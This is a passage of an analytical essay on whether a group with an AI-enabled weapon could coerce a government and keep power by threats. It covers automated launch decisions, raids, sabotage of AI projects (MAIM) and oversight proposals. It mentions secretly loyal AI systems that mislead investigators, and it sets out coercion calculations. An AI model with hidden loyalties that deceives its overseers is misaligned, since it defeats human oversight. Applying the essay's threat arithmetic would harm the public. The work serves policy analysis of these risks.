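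A group would find it harder to tie its hands, because it has no voters to punish it for backing down, no allies who would lose faith in it and no troops stationed abroad whose deaths would draw it into a fight. Members who have threatened a government can expect prison if they back down, but they can expect prison or worse if they carry out the threat, so the law ties their hands only if surrender would be the worse outcome for them. A leader's followers might remove him for backing down, but they might just as easily desert him for going ahead.

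States often combine the two methods. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money whether or not war comes, and improves the state's chances if it does. In his model, unlike models with only one of these effects, a state may bluff even when it mobilises. This is another reason for caution about the higher success rate of threats backed by a show of force. A group's closest equivalent would be moving its weapons into position, but a government that couldn't see them would learn nothing from this.

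But Trager (2024) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even a private threat that does its sender no direct harm can convey information, because states know that a threat can make others see them as hostile, and they threaten anyway when they care enough. A group whose members the government can identify takes a similar risk when it makes a threat. An anonymous group risks much less, so its threats should convey less.

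A cheap weapon might also weaken a threat. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in *Cheap Threats* that American threats became less effective after the Cold War because drones, contractors and allies had made war cheap for the United States. She found that American compellent threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. Sechser notes in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that these rates rest on only 19 cases. When he reclassifies three doubtful successes, the Cold War rate falls to 27%.

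Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt that a state would use force if it really had little to lose by doing so. This is a good objection, and it applies to a group with an inexpensive AI-designed weapon. The government might believe that the group would strike once but doubt that it could keep going. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi similarly expected the United States to "drop a few bombs and go home."

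### Leaving the decision to a machine

If nobody believes that a group would carry out a suicidal threat, the group could hand the decision to a computer. This resembles a tactic in the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. The Soviet Perimeter system only partly automated the decision, because it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

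In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether full automation would make a nuclear threat more persuasive. Respondents read about an imagined 2030 crisis in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version people control the launch, and in the other AI launches the weapon automatically when Russia's warning systems detect such an attack. In both versions British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system is switched on.

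| Respondents | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | Support for defying it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

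Members of the public each read one version of the threat, either automated or not, while the MPs read both in random order. In the first study, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the other. The second study's milder wording omitted the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision.

Oddly, automation made the MPs less willing to defy Russia without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented threat would be easier to use as an excuse for backing down.

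Making the nuclear threat explicit affected the MPs' estimates more than automating it did. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports how MPs responded to a vague warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat raised their estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use by nearly four points. Automating the threat added only about half a point, which could easily be chance.

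Automation also made the public more afraid of accidents. In the first study, it added more than 13 points to respondents' estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did nothing. In the compliance condition, p and a therefore rose by about the same amount, so giving in should have looked no more attractive than before, yet respondents became more willing to do it. Either they didn't weigh the two risks as the model assumes, or the averages conceal differences among respondents. Even so, automating a threat might not sway a government, because a cabinet with expert advisers might subtract a from p and see that giving in had become no more attractive.

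Another reason the experiments are weak evidence about a small group is that respondents knew Russia had nuclear weapons and were told in the scenario that the automated system was real. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that proving such a system is real would be extremely hard. A state would be unlikely to share the system's code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it, and if automation makes threats more effective, states have a reason to lie about having it. A group would face the same problem and would also have to prove that it had a weapon.

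A machine is also better suited to deterrence than to compellence. It can detect a missile launch or a raid on a building, but not whether a government has honestly handed over power. A person would have to judge that, and the government could bargain with that person or hope for mercy. If the group kept an off switch, the government would have a reason to seize it. If the machine had no off switch, a misunderstanding about compliance could trigger the disaster both sides were trying to avoid.

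Schelling thought that states used several methods of tying their own hands, but Reiter (2025, *Introduction*) argues that states avoid them. Leaders want to be able to stay out of a war that would be a mistake, especially a nuclear one. A desperate group might care less about keeping that freedom. But a group that hoped to govern would have good reason to keep it, and ministers who knew this would be slow to believe it had given up control.

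### Seeming reckless

A leader who can't commit himself in advance to carrying out a threat can try to convince others that he is irrational enough to do it anyway. Reiter cites Richard Nixon, who pretended to be crazy in negotiations with North Vietnam. Downes and Glaser list the nuclear threat that Nixon's government made in 1969 to help end the war as a failure.

A small group could benefit from seeming reckless, which takes few resources and no army. It would also make threats to use the worst weapons more believable, since a sane owner would hardly ever use them. But a government also has to trust the group not to attack after it gets what it demands. With the very destructive weapon from the earlier examples, suppose a reputation for recklessness raised the chance of attack to 0.30 if the government refuses (p) and 0.25 if it complies (a). The largest successful demand would then rise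 from 10 to 40. If a rose to 0.29 instead, the group couldn't win anything.

If ministers think the group's leader is mad, they may also decide that attacking him is safer than waiting, and his own followers may decide the same.

A leader could try to avoid these problems by presenting himself as reasonable and blaming the danger on followers he can't control. States have done something similar by letting junior commanders decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Blaming followers makes the threat easier to believe, but it gives the government less reason to comply, because a leader who can't control his followers during the crisis can't credibly promise to control them afterward.

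## Could states deter, disarm or wait out such a group?

A government that believes a group's threat has options besides giving in or suffering the harm. It can threaten the group in return, which lowers p if the members come to fear using their weapon. It can try to seize the weapon first, or prepare for an attack to reduce H, the harm the group can do. Governments can also act years earlier to keep small groups from getting such weapons.

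### What a state can threaten in return

A state can threaten a small group's members, their families, their money and, in some cases, their data centres, although the group has no cities to threaten. But it can do this only if it knows who the members are. Generous and colleagues note that punishment deters only aggressors who think they might get caught. Satellites that detect launches and scientists who analyse nuclear material make it very hard to hide who carried out a nuclear attack. Sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons are harder to trace, and an attacker could use AI to spread false evidence about who was responsible.

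| The group | What the state can threaten | Can the state tell who is responsible? | What weakens the state's threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outsiders | Prison or death, once it finds them | It may know only a pseudonym | Members may expect never to be found |
| Known company leaders | Their freedom, money and data centres | Yes, though many employees may be innocent | The weapon may no longer need anything the state can seize |
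| Officials in the government | Dismissal and prosecution | It knows the officials but perhaps not which of them are plotting | The plotters may control the police |

Company leaders are the easiest to pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the data centres behind the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. A state can therefore find them and cut them off. But the threat of being cut off loses most of its force once the leaders have copied their model elsewhere or finished a weapon that works without the model.

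Punishment also has to depend on what the group does next. If a member expects to lose 90 by surrendering and 100 by attacking, only the difference of 10 deters him. A government may deter him better by offering a short sentence for surrender than by threatening a harsher one for an attack. Threatening his family might frighten him more, but a democracy can't lawfully hurt a plotter's children, so a group willing to kill strangers can make the more brutal threat.

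A government's nuclear weapons are almost useless against a faction in its own capital, because a strike there would kill its own citizens. The plotters might even be in the building where the government would have to give the order.

If a faction threatens a nuclear power abroad, that government can threaten to retaliate against the faction's country, but this mainly frightens people the faction may already be holding hostage. The government might also blame the wrong people. After Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that played Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. A government that thought this way could mistake a private group's threat for an official one and retaliate against a state that was itself a victim.

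### Raids, power cuts and informers

Arresting the group would remove the danger, but a failed attempt might provoke the attack. The prospect of a raid alone seems to have prompted Aum Shinrikyo to attack.

Let s be the chance that a raid secures the weapon before anyone uses it, and q the chance that the group uses the weapon if the raid fails. The expected loss from a raid is then

(1 − s) × q × H

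A raid is better than simply refusing when (1 − s) × q is less than p. If q is 0.5 and p is 0.05, the police need more than a 90% chance of success. If p is 0.30, they need more than 40%. So a group that makes its threat more believable also gives the government more reason to raid it, because refusing without a raid has become more dangerous.

Whether a raid is better than surrender depends on how much harm the group can do. In the earlier example, the government loses 300 by giving up power and another 200 to later demands. Suppose also that p is 0.30, q is 0.5, and the chance of harm despite compliance is 3%. If the threatened harm is 1,000, the expected loss is 530 from surrendering, 300 from refusing, and 200 from a raid with a 60% chance of success. If the harm is 10,000, these losses become 800, 3,000 and 2,000, and the government should raid only if its chance of success is above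 84%.

A group can make a raid less likely to succeed by keeping weapons at several sites. If the police have a 90% chance of securing each of three sites, and the outcomes are independent, they have about a 73% chance of securing all three. The group could also rig a weapon to go off if it loses contact with its owners, but then a power failure or a broken cable might set it off.

Cutting off a group's electricity or computing power is less drastic than a raid, and the government can restore the supply when the group gives way. Truman used this kind of pressure against de Gaulle. It would work best against a group that needs a running AI system to keep finding new ways into computer networks. A group that has stored a pathogen or a fleet of drones could keep up its threats without a data centre.

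A government can also try to divide the group. If it offers immunity to the first member who talks, each member has to worry that another will talk first. Members who joined for money or influence may also be unwilling to see a city destroyed. But a leader who suspects an informer may act sooner, so the offer works best when the government can protect the informer and move against the group at once.

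AI makes informers scarcer by replacing people who might have talked. Forethought proposes configuring AI systems to alert independent people outside the group when somebody asks for help with a coup. It also recommends secure reporting channels for human whistleblowers and protection from retaliation. Forethought warns that secretly loyal AI systems could give a plotter's opponents misleading advice. A government investigating an AI company could therefore be misled if it used that company's models to plan the investigation.

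### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

All of this is easier before the group has its weapon. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give a rival overwhelming power. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

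Sabotage would start small. Delaney's paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ranks the possible measures by severity, from cyberattacks on AI training, through covert damage to data centres and the assassination of researchers, to missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say the clearest reason to act would be a project in which AI systems engineered the next generation of AI entirely by themselves.

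MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, unlike nuclear deterrence. A state would disrupt a project because it saw a danger coming, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the saboteur could even stay anonymous, since developers who expect sabotage have reason to be cautious whoever carries it out.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains with a formal model why states might feel great pressure to act early. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

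(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the cost of nuclear war and I is the cost of making the attempt. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, winning has to be worth more than about 122 if the strike has a 90% chance of working, but more than 9,100 if it has a 10% chance. Forces that can retaliate thus make both sides willing to wait. The model assumes that whoever first builds and controls artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at most mental work, will dominate everyone else completely. The loser then has nothing to retaliate with, so waiting is no longer safe.

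That assumption looks doubtful for rival nuclear powers, because finding every submarine and launcher is so hard. It is more plausible for a government that faces plotters at home and can't use its nuclear weapons on them. If ministers expect to be unable to counter a finished weapon, they have good reason to act while the group is still building it, even on weak evidence.

MAIM would work only under narrow conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that states would need red lines they could monitor, the ability to carry out sabotage, and the will to do it. Security at AI projects would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet poor enough to let rival states watch progress and interfere. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal's supporters admit.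 In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM can be as reliable as nuclear deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has shut down the American power grid, though rivals may have had other reasons not to. David Abecassis objects that AI could improve itself so fast, over days or weeks, that rivals would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this would take months to years.

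The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Suppose success is worth 1,000 and the project has a 20% chance of surviving sabotage. Continuing is then worth 200 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat deters only if sabotage also brings losses of more than 200 beyond the project itself, such as a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its defiance would give others clear evidence of its intentions. Their reply makes a reasonable case that sabotage delays a project, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would persuade a state to stop.

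Delaney breaks the argument that MAIM would slow AI development into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work. These numbers are one analyst's judgment, but they show how a plan can be likely to fail even when each step is likely to succeed.

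Other researchers worry more about the war that an attack might start. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a project promising decisive military superiority would give nuclear rivals a rational motive to attack it before completion. Those rivals might hope to keep a limited strike from growing into a full nuclear war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash offer a framework for judging when AI development might tempt states into preventive war. According to Patell and Guest, writers disagree enormously about the odds of such a war, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a study led by Burdette at the low end.

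Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead. Even a mistaken fear of a first strike might make them quicker to use force in a crisis. A small group that bluffed about a decisive weapon could cause the same fear, and might provoke an attack on its country's data centres without gaining anything.

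Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms will probably make it temporary. They also say MAIM could help a small group take over by concentrating power in fewer hands. For example, a government that feared sabotage might move its AI work into a protected site and let fewer people in. This would hinder foreign spies, but it would also make it harder for legislators and auditors to notice a plot.

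MAIM may still be useful against a group that needs a huge data centre to develop its weapon, but it offers little against one that has already finished the weapon or stolen a model small enough to run elsewhere. If the data centre is in a government's own territory, the government can also send inspectors with a warrant, which is simpler than sabotage and carries no risk of starting a war.

Some alternatives aim to reduce the fear that leads to preventive attacks. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise never to use AI to threaten another country's survival. They find that such promises are hardest to believe when everyone expects a large shift in power, because a penalty that seems enormous today might mean little to whoever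 ends up with the most power. A company leader's promise not to misuse a decisive weapon would be hard to believe for the same reason.

### Refusing and holding out

A government that can't find the weapon may still be able to live with the threat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, rather than race to build AGI or try to stop others from building it. Frelinger and Mueller have rival states in mind. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) identifies measures that would help individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and governments withstand AI accidents. Some of these measures should also help against extortion, since a hospital's generator is about as useful whether an accident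 or an attack cut the power.

Even partial protection can greatly reduce what a group can win by threats. With the limited weapon in the earlier table, the group threatens harm of 100 and can win demands of up to 20. If backups and emergency supplies halve the harm to 50 and everything else stays the same, that ceiling falls to 5. It falls only to 10 if the loss from later demands is also halved, because the group could then extort less in future.

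Generous and colleagues suggest that, if powerful chemical or biological agents became widely available, a country could fund a distributed system for producing countermeasures quickly. They also observe that governments have been very reluctant to pay for protection against dangers that may never appear. Even when governments do pay, resilience has limits, because a backup power station helps against hackers but no backup can replace people who are killed.

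The way a state divides authority also affects whether threats work. If one person can surrender the country, the group has to frighten only that person. Its task is harder if surrender requires the agreement of a cabinet, a legislature and regional governments, or if officials under threat automatically pass their powers to successors elsewhere. Costa Rica changed presidents during the Conti gang's attack, and the new president also refused to pay.

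A constitution could go further and make orders given under duress invalid. The group would then gain nothing by demanding the surrender of power, because the resulting orders would have no force. But the group has to know about the rule and believe that officials would follow it. Otherwise it may carry out its threat against a government that cannot lawfully comply. Dispersed authority can also slow a raid or an evacuation, so a state might want to make surrender difficult while leaving emergency services free to act quickly.

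Refusal is stronger if many governments refuse together. Other countries could send engineers, medicine and money to the one under attack, and could agree beforehand not to recognise a government installed by extortion. A group with a limited stock of drones or limited hidden access to computers would have to divide these among more targets as more countries joined the refusal. This would not weaken the threat of a contagious disease, because a single outbreak could threaten all of them.

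Collective refusal is fragile, though. If each of ten governments has an independent 90% chance of holding out, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. A single government that gave in could provide the group with money and a safe territory. Each government might also hope the others would bear the risk of refusing. A promise to share the costs of an attack would make holding out easier, but governments would have to agree on it before they knew which country the group would target.

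Holding out also makes sense only if time favours the government. Defenders may repair their networks, develop a vaccine or gain access to AI as good as the group's. Generous and colleagues note that openly available models are not far behind those of the leading companies, which suggests that exclusive access may not last long, though it also makes dangerous knowledge harder to keep secret. But if the group can use each month to build more weapons, a government that waits may face a worse choice later.

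### Keeping the weapon out of a few hands

Forethought wants protections in place before AI can meaningfully help a coup. A coup becomes much more likely if one person controls a dangerous capability, but giving everyone access would also give it to terrorists and hostile states. Forethought would therefore share ordinary capabilities widely and give the dangerous ones to several parties who can watch each other, including auditors and representatives of both the executive and the legislature. Advanced hacking ability should go first to those securing critical systems, as it did under Project Glasswing. Even then, several people should monitor its use, because a supposed defender could secretly exploit a flaw instead of repairing it.

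Forethought's rule on weapons research matters most for preventing rule by threat. Under this rule, once AI can develop serious weapons, neither a private company nor a few officials should pursue such research without substantial oversight from other government bodies. This could stop a group at the design stage, before it has a weapon to threaten anyone with.

Forethought also says that militaries should use AI from several independent projects to develop their systems, mainly to prevent one developer from planting secret loyalties throughout an army. Using several suppliers would also make it less likely that a single software flaw could disable everything, and investigators who suspected one company's models could use another's.

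Written rules alone won't restrain an executive who has administrator rights. Forethought recommends requiring several people to approve access to models that lack safeguards, dividing development among separate teams, and storing digital fingerprints of finished models to reveal tampering. It also recommends giving independent auditors access to models' internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and its full history.

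Technology companies committed to some oversight in 2026. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

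Embedded evaluators could make it much harder for a company to hide what its internal models can do, if they can examine those models and report their findings outside the company. An auditor could check whether an executive has bypassed the company's controls. But a company can satisfy an auditor about its general safety procedures without giving the deep access that Forethought thinks is necessary to find secret loyalties.

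The commitments do less about who holds power. They let evaluators and auditors observe a company's capabilities, but they don't require the company to share them with other institutions, put weapons research under several government bodies, or make the military buy from several suppliers. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, whereas Forethought wants information to reach legislators from all the major parties, because a head of state might also misuse the technology.

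Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed protections while trying to seize power. It still expects the protections to help, partly because many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Some protections would be hard for one person to remove, such as contract terms that a government can't change by itself. And an executive who suddenly threw out the evaluators would alert the government while police could probably still enter the building safely.

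## Could threats alone keep a group in power for years?

If a state's defences fail and its cabinet gives in, the group has won a concession but doesn't yet govern. Governing requires millions of people to comply every day, including in many things the group never thought to order. A group that relies on threats has to get this compliance from people it can't supervise, using a weapon it built to frighten a cabinet.

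### The case for ruling through the top

The strongest argument that threats could sustain lasting rule is that the group would only have to coerce the few people at the top of the state, because everyone below already obeys them. A tax inspector collects what the finance ministry tells him to collect, and the police arrest the people named in a court's warrant. If the ministers kept the threat secret, neither the inspector nor the police would know they were working for the group. The group could also use the state's punishments, which range from parking fines to life in prison.

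A group that secretly threatened a government's ministers might influence policy for years. Governments change hands regularly without most officials changing how they work, and the group could have ministers reward useful officials from the treasury. But secrecy limits what the group can order. Ministers could drop an investigation or give the group's company a contract and call it policy. They would find it much harder to explain abolishing elections or putting the army under a private citizen. They could also lose office, and then the group would have to reveal itself to their successors and threaten them too. To rule openly, the group would need officials to keep obeying ministers who they knew were acting under duress.

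### Prague, March 1939

Germany's takeover of the Czech lands in March 1939 is a good test of this argument, because a threat to one man won the surrender. Czechoslovakia had lost its fortified borderlands under the Munich Agreement six months earlier, and Slovakia had just declared independence. President Emil Hácha, an elderly judge, went to Berlin to plead for what was left. At 1.15 a.m. on 15 March, Hitler told him that German troops would invade at six. He said the troops would crush any resistance, but the Czechs would keep some autonomy if they did not fight.

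These details come from minutes by a German diplomat, Walther Hewel, which Harvard Law School's library publishes as *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha*. A Nuremberg prosecutor warned that the minutes were biased by their source, according to a transcript on PHDN, a French history site. The most famous threat of the night isn't in the minutes. The Nuremberg judgment, also on PHDN, found that Hermann Göring, head of the German air force, threatened to destroy Prague completely from the air. According to Radio Prague International's *March 15, 1939*, Hácha at first refused to sign and collapsed after hearing this threat. He then signed, and Czech forces offered almost no resistance.

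The threat worked, but Hitler didn't rely on Hácha's government to control the country. According to Hewel's minutes, Hitler said he believed Hácha was sincere but doubted that the Czech government could control the whole population. Hácha asked how he could hold back an entire nation within four hours. When he suggested that there might be another way to disarm the Czech army, Hitler replied that only the German army could do it. After Hácha agreed to surrender, Hitler thought clashes were possible in places that word of the surrender hadn't reached, but he expected his troops to enter largely unopposed.

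Hitler's doubts may have been partly an excuse, since he had already decided to invade. Radio Prague International's *Occupation and betrayal* (2008) describes Hácha's choice as one between occupation and destruction, so Germany used the threat to make him let its army in. Prague is strong evidence that a threat can make a government surrender overnight, but because the army then entered, we can't tell whether a threat alone would have kept the country obedient.

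Later events suggest that the threat to bomb Prague wouldn't have been enough on its own. Hácha remained president in name until 1945, and Czech ministries kept working under German supervision, which fits the argument for ruling through existing leaders. But his prime minister, Alois Eliáš, secretly kept in touch with the resistance and the government in exile. German police arrested him in 1941, and the Germans executed him the next year. A group that could only destroy Prague would have had no police of its own to catch him, and bombing the city over one disloyal minister would have been absurd.

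### Rule without a garrison

Empires have sometimes controlled territory for generations with few troops there. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) cites the client states along Rome's borders in the first century, which the Romans kept in line with subsidies, favours and the threat of military intervention. It also quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak, who says the Ottoman Turks had too few men to hunt down rebels, so they held village chiefs and town notables responsible for them, and an occasional massacre served as a warning for decades.

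The Mongols are an even closer case. After they conquered the Russian principalities around 1240, they kept no large occupying army in most of them. Russian princes needed the khan's permission to rule, and by the fourteenth century they were collecting his tribute themselves. When the city of Tver rebelled against the khan's envoy in 1327, Prince Ivan of Moscow helped a Mongol army punish it, and Moscow benefited from its rival's ruin. The princes paid tribute, with interruptions, until the late fifteenth century.

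People may obey a distant ruler for a very long time, but the emperor, the sultan and the khan each had soldiers who could return, burn one rebellious town, spare the next and put a different man in charge. They also left most of daily government to local rulers. A group that wanted only an annual payment and to be left alone would be making similarly limited demands, but it would have no soldiers to send if the payments stopped.

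### Telling disobedience from bad luck

Padró i Miquel and Yared use a formal model to explain why indirect rule needs repeated violence. In the model, a ruler relies on a local leader to prevent trouble, such as riots or tax evasion. The ruler can see how much trouble there is but not how hard the leader tried to prevent it, so he cannot tell negligence from bad luck. The leader makes an effort only if he expects to be punished after serious trouble. The ruler must sometimes punish him even when he has done his best, because otherwise the threat would stop working.

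Punishment hurts the ruler too, and nothing commits him to carrying it out. In the model he punishes only because he expects obedience to resume afterwards, so every intervention has to end. The harsher the intervention, the sooner cooperation has to resume to make it worthwhile for him. This is a problem for a group whose weapon would wreck the ministries it depends on, because little obedience could resume afterwards. The ruler in the model can also send in his own forces and do the leader's job himself, which a small group can't do.

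Uncertainty gives a government less reason to obey, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the group demands a monthly payment. The government falls short by accident in 10% of months when ministers do their best, and falls short in 30% of months when they don't. If the group attacks after the first shortfall, an obedient government has about a 72% chance of being attacked within a year, and a disobedient one has about a 99% chance. Obedience lowers the risk by only 27 percentage points. The group could forgive small shortfalls, but ministers could then underpay slightly without being attacked.

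Advanced AI might reduce this uncertainty. A group that forced a government to open its databases could have AI systems check far more accounts, emails and camera footage than human inspectors could. The group would catch more cheating and make fewer mistakes about who was responsible. But officials could keep sensitive matters off computers, and the group would still have to decide what to do to the people it caught.

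Repeated dealings could also make the group's promises more believable. A group that attacks an obedient government loses future payments, so it has a reason to keep its word that a one-time extortionist lacks. That reason weakens if the group expects to lose its power soon or finds a way to run the country without the current ministers.

### A weapon too large for small offences

Most disobedience is minor, and a threat of catastrophe is a poor way to deter it. Suppose an official would gain 1 by ignoring an order. An ordinary state has a 10% chance of catching him, and a 90% chance of fining him 20 if it does. His expected loss is 1.8, so he obeys. Now suppose the only punishment is an attack as bad for him as a 10,000 fine, and the group has a one in 10,000 chance of launching it over a single caught offence. With the same chance of being caught, his expected loss is 0.1, so he ignores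 the order, even though the attack would be 500 times worse for him than the fine of 20.

The group could deter him by attacking in response to slightly more than one in every 1,000 offences it caught. But in a country of millions, people would soon commit 1,000 offences, including honest mistakes, so the group would have to carry out its catastrophic threat repeatedly.

The coerced government can fine a disobedient official for the group, but only if the people who do the fining and arresting are willing. If a supervisor overlooks the offence, the police warn the suspect, and the judge acquits him, each of them also commits a small offence that the group can't easily punish. Ministers may give the required orders and be secretly pleased when nobody follows them.

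Fear could also make people police each other. If a town might be attacked for disobedience, its residents have a reason to stop troublemakers, as the Ottoman notables did. But the group would need to know where the disobedience came from and to hit that place without destroying its neighbours. Drones or an attack on the town's power supply might be precise enough, though each use would consume drones or hidden network access that the group might be unable to replace. A contagious disease couldn't be confined to one town. Collective punishment also tempts each person to cheat, because one person's evasion barely changes the risk to the whole town.

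### When many people refuse

The American scholar Gene Sharp argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that rulers depend on the obedience of officials, soldiers and workers, and lose power when enough of them withhold it. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested the effectiveness of civil resistance, meaning organised refusal without violence. They compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the mainly nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

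Many of the rulers in the data on nonviolent campaigns had police and soldiers who could arrest or shoot protesters. A group without either should find it harder to stop a strike. But we can't infer the odds against such a group from these figures, because people may start nonviolent campaigns where they already expect to win, the success rate has fallen since 2010, and none of the campaigns faced an opponent that could credibly threaten to kill a city's whole population. A crowd is also easy to threaten, since the group could give it an hour to go home before attacking.

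The Kapp Putsch of March 1920 shows that people in power can do little when nobody will work for them. Rebel troops took Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as head of the German government. The regular army's leaders wouldn't fire on the rebels, but workers called a general strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up within days. On the AXRP podcast, Tom Davidson describes a slower failure in Ghana, where soldiers who had seized power gave it back after widespread dissatisfaction. Kapp and the Ghanaian officers had soldiers on the streets, which a group relying on threats alone would not have.

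Partial, hidden refusal is even harder to punish. The political scientist James Scott lived in a Malaysian village in the late 1970s. His book *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) describes how poor farmers there resisted richer ones by working slowly, pretending not to understand, pilfering and complying only for show. They made no demands that could be refused and had no leader to threaten. Civil servants can do the same. An engineer who takes three weeks over a two-day repair may be sabotaging the group, waiting for parts or incompetent.

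Such resistance seldom overthrows anyone by itself, and many dictatorships have lived with it for decades. A group that wanted only money and luxury could live with it too. It would cause more trouble for a group that needed the state to do difficult things well, such as building advanced factories or finding spies.

Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience may lose their power once AI can replace the people who refuse to work. That is a serious danger, but a group with enough robots to replace police officers, electricians and soldiers would no longer rule by threat alone.

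### How long the monopoly might last

A group could overcome all these difficulties and still lose power because others acquired the same capabilities. An employee might leak the model, a rival company might catch up, or a foreign developer might release a similar model for anyone to download.

The gap between the best closed AI models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough idea of how quickly capabilities spread. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if an open model counts as having caught up only when its estimated score is higher than the closed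 model's. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The four-month estimate probably understates how far open models lag in the capabilities that matter here. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

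The lag also seems somewhat longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from July 2026, put it at about four months on tests of individual skills and just under seven on long simulated attacks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and isn't evidence about other capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in AISI's comparison, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

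These estimates don't cover weapons design, and they can't include a model that a few executives have kept secret. If the executives hid the model for six months before a comparable one came out, and open models took another seven months to catch up, the group would stay ahead of the public for about a year. Competing companies might end its monopoly sooner. But Forethought points out that once AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous difference in ability.

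The group might also use the government to protect its lead. Forethought expects that a leading developer could buy up chips, sabotage its competitors or lobby for restrictions on them. A group that controlled ministers could have them shut down its domestic rivals. Foreign rivals would be harder to shut down. To stop Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, the group would have to compel a nuclear power as well as its own government. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can withdraw every copy.

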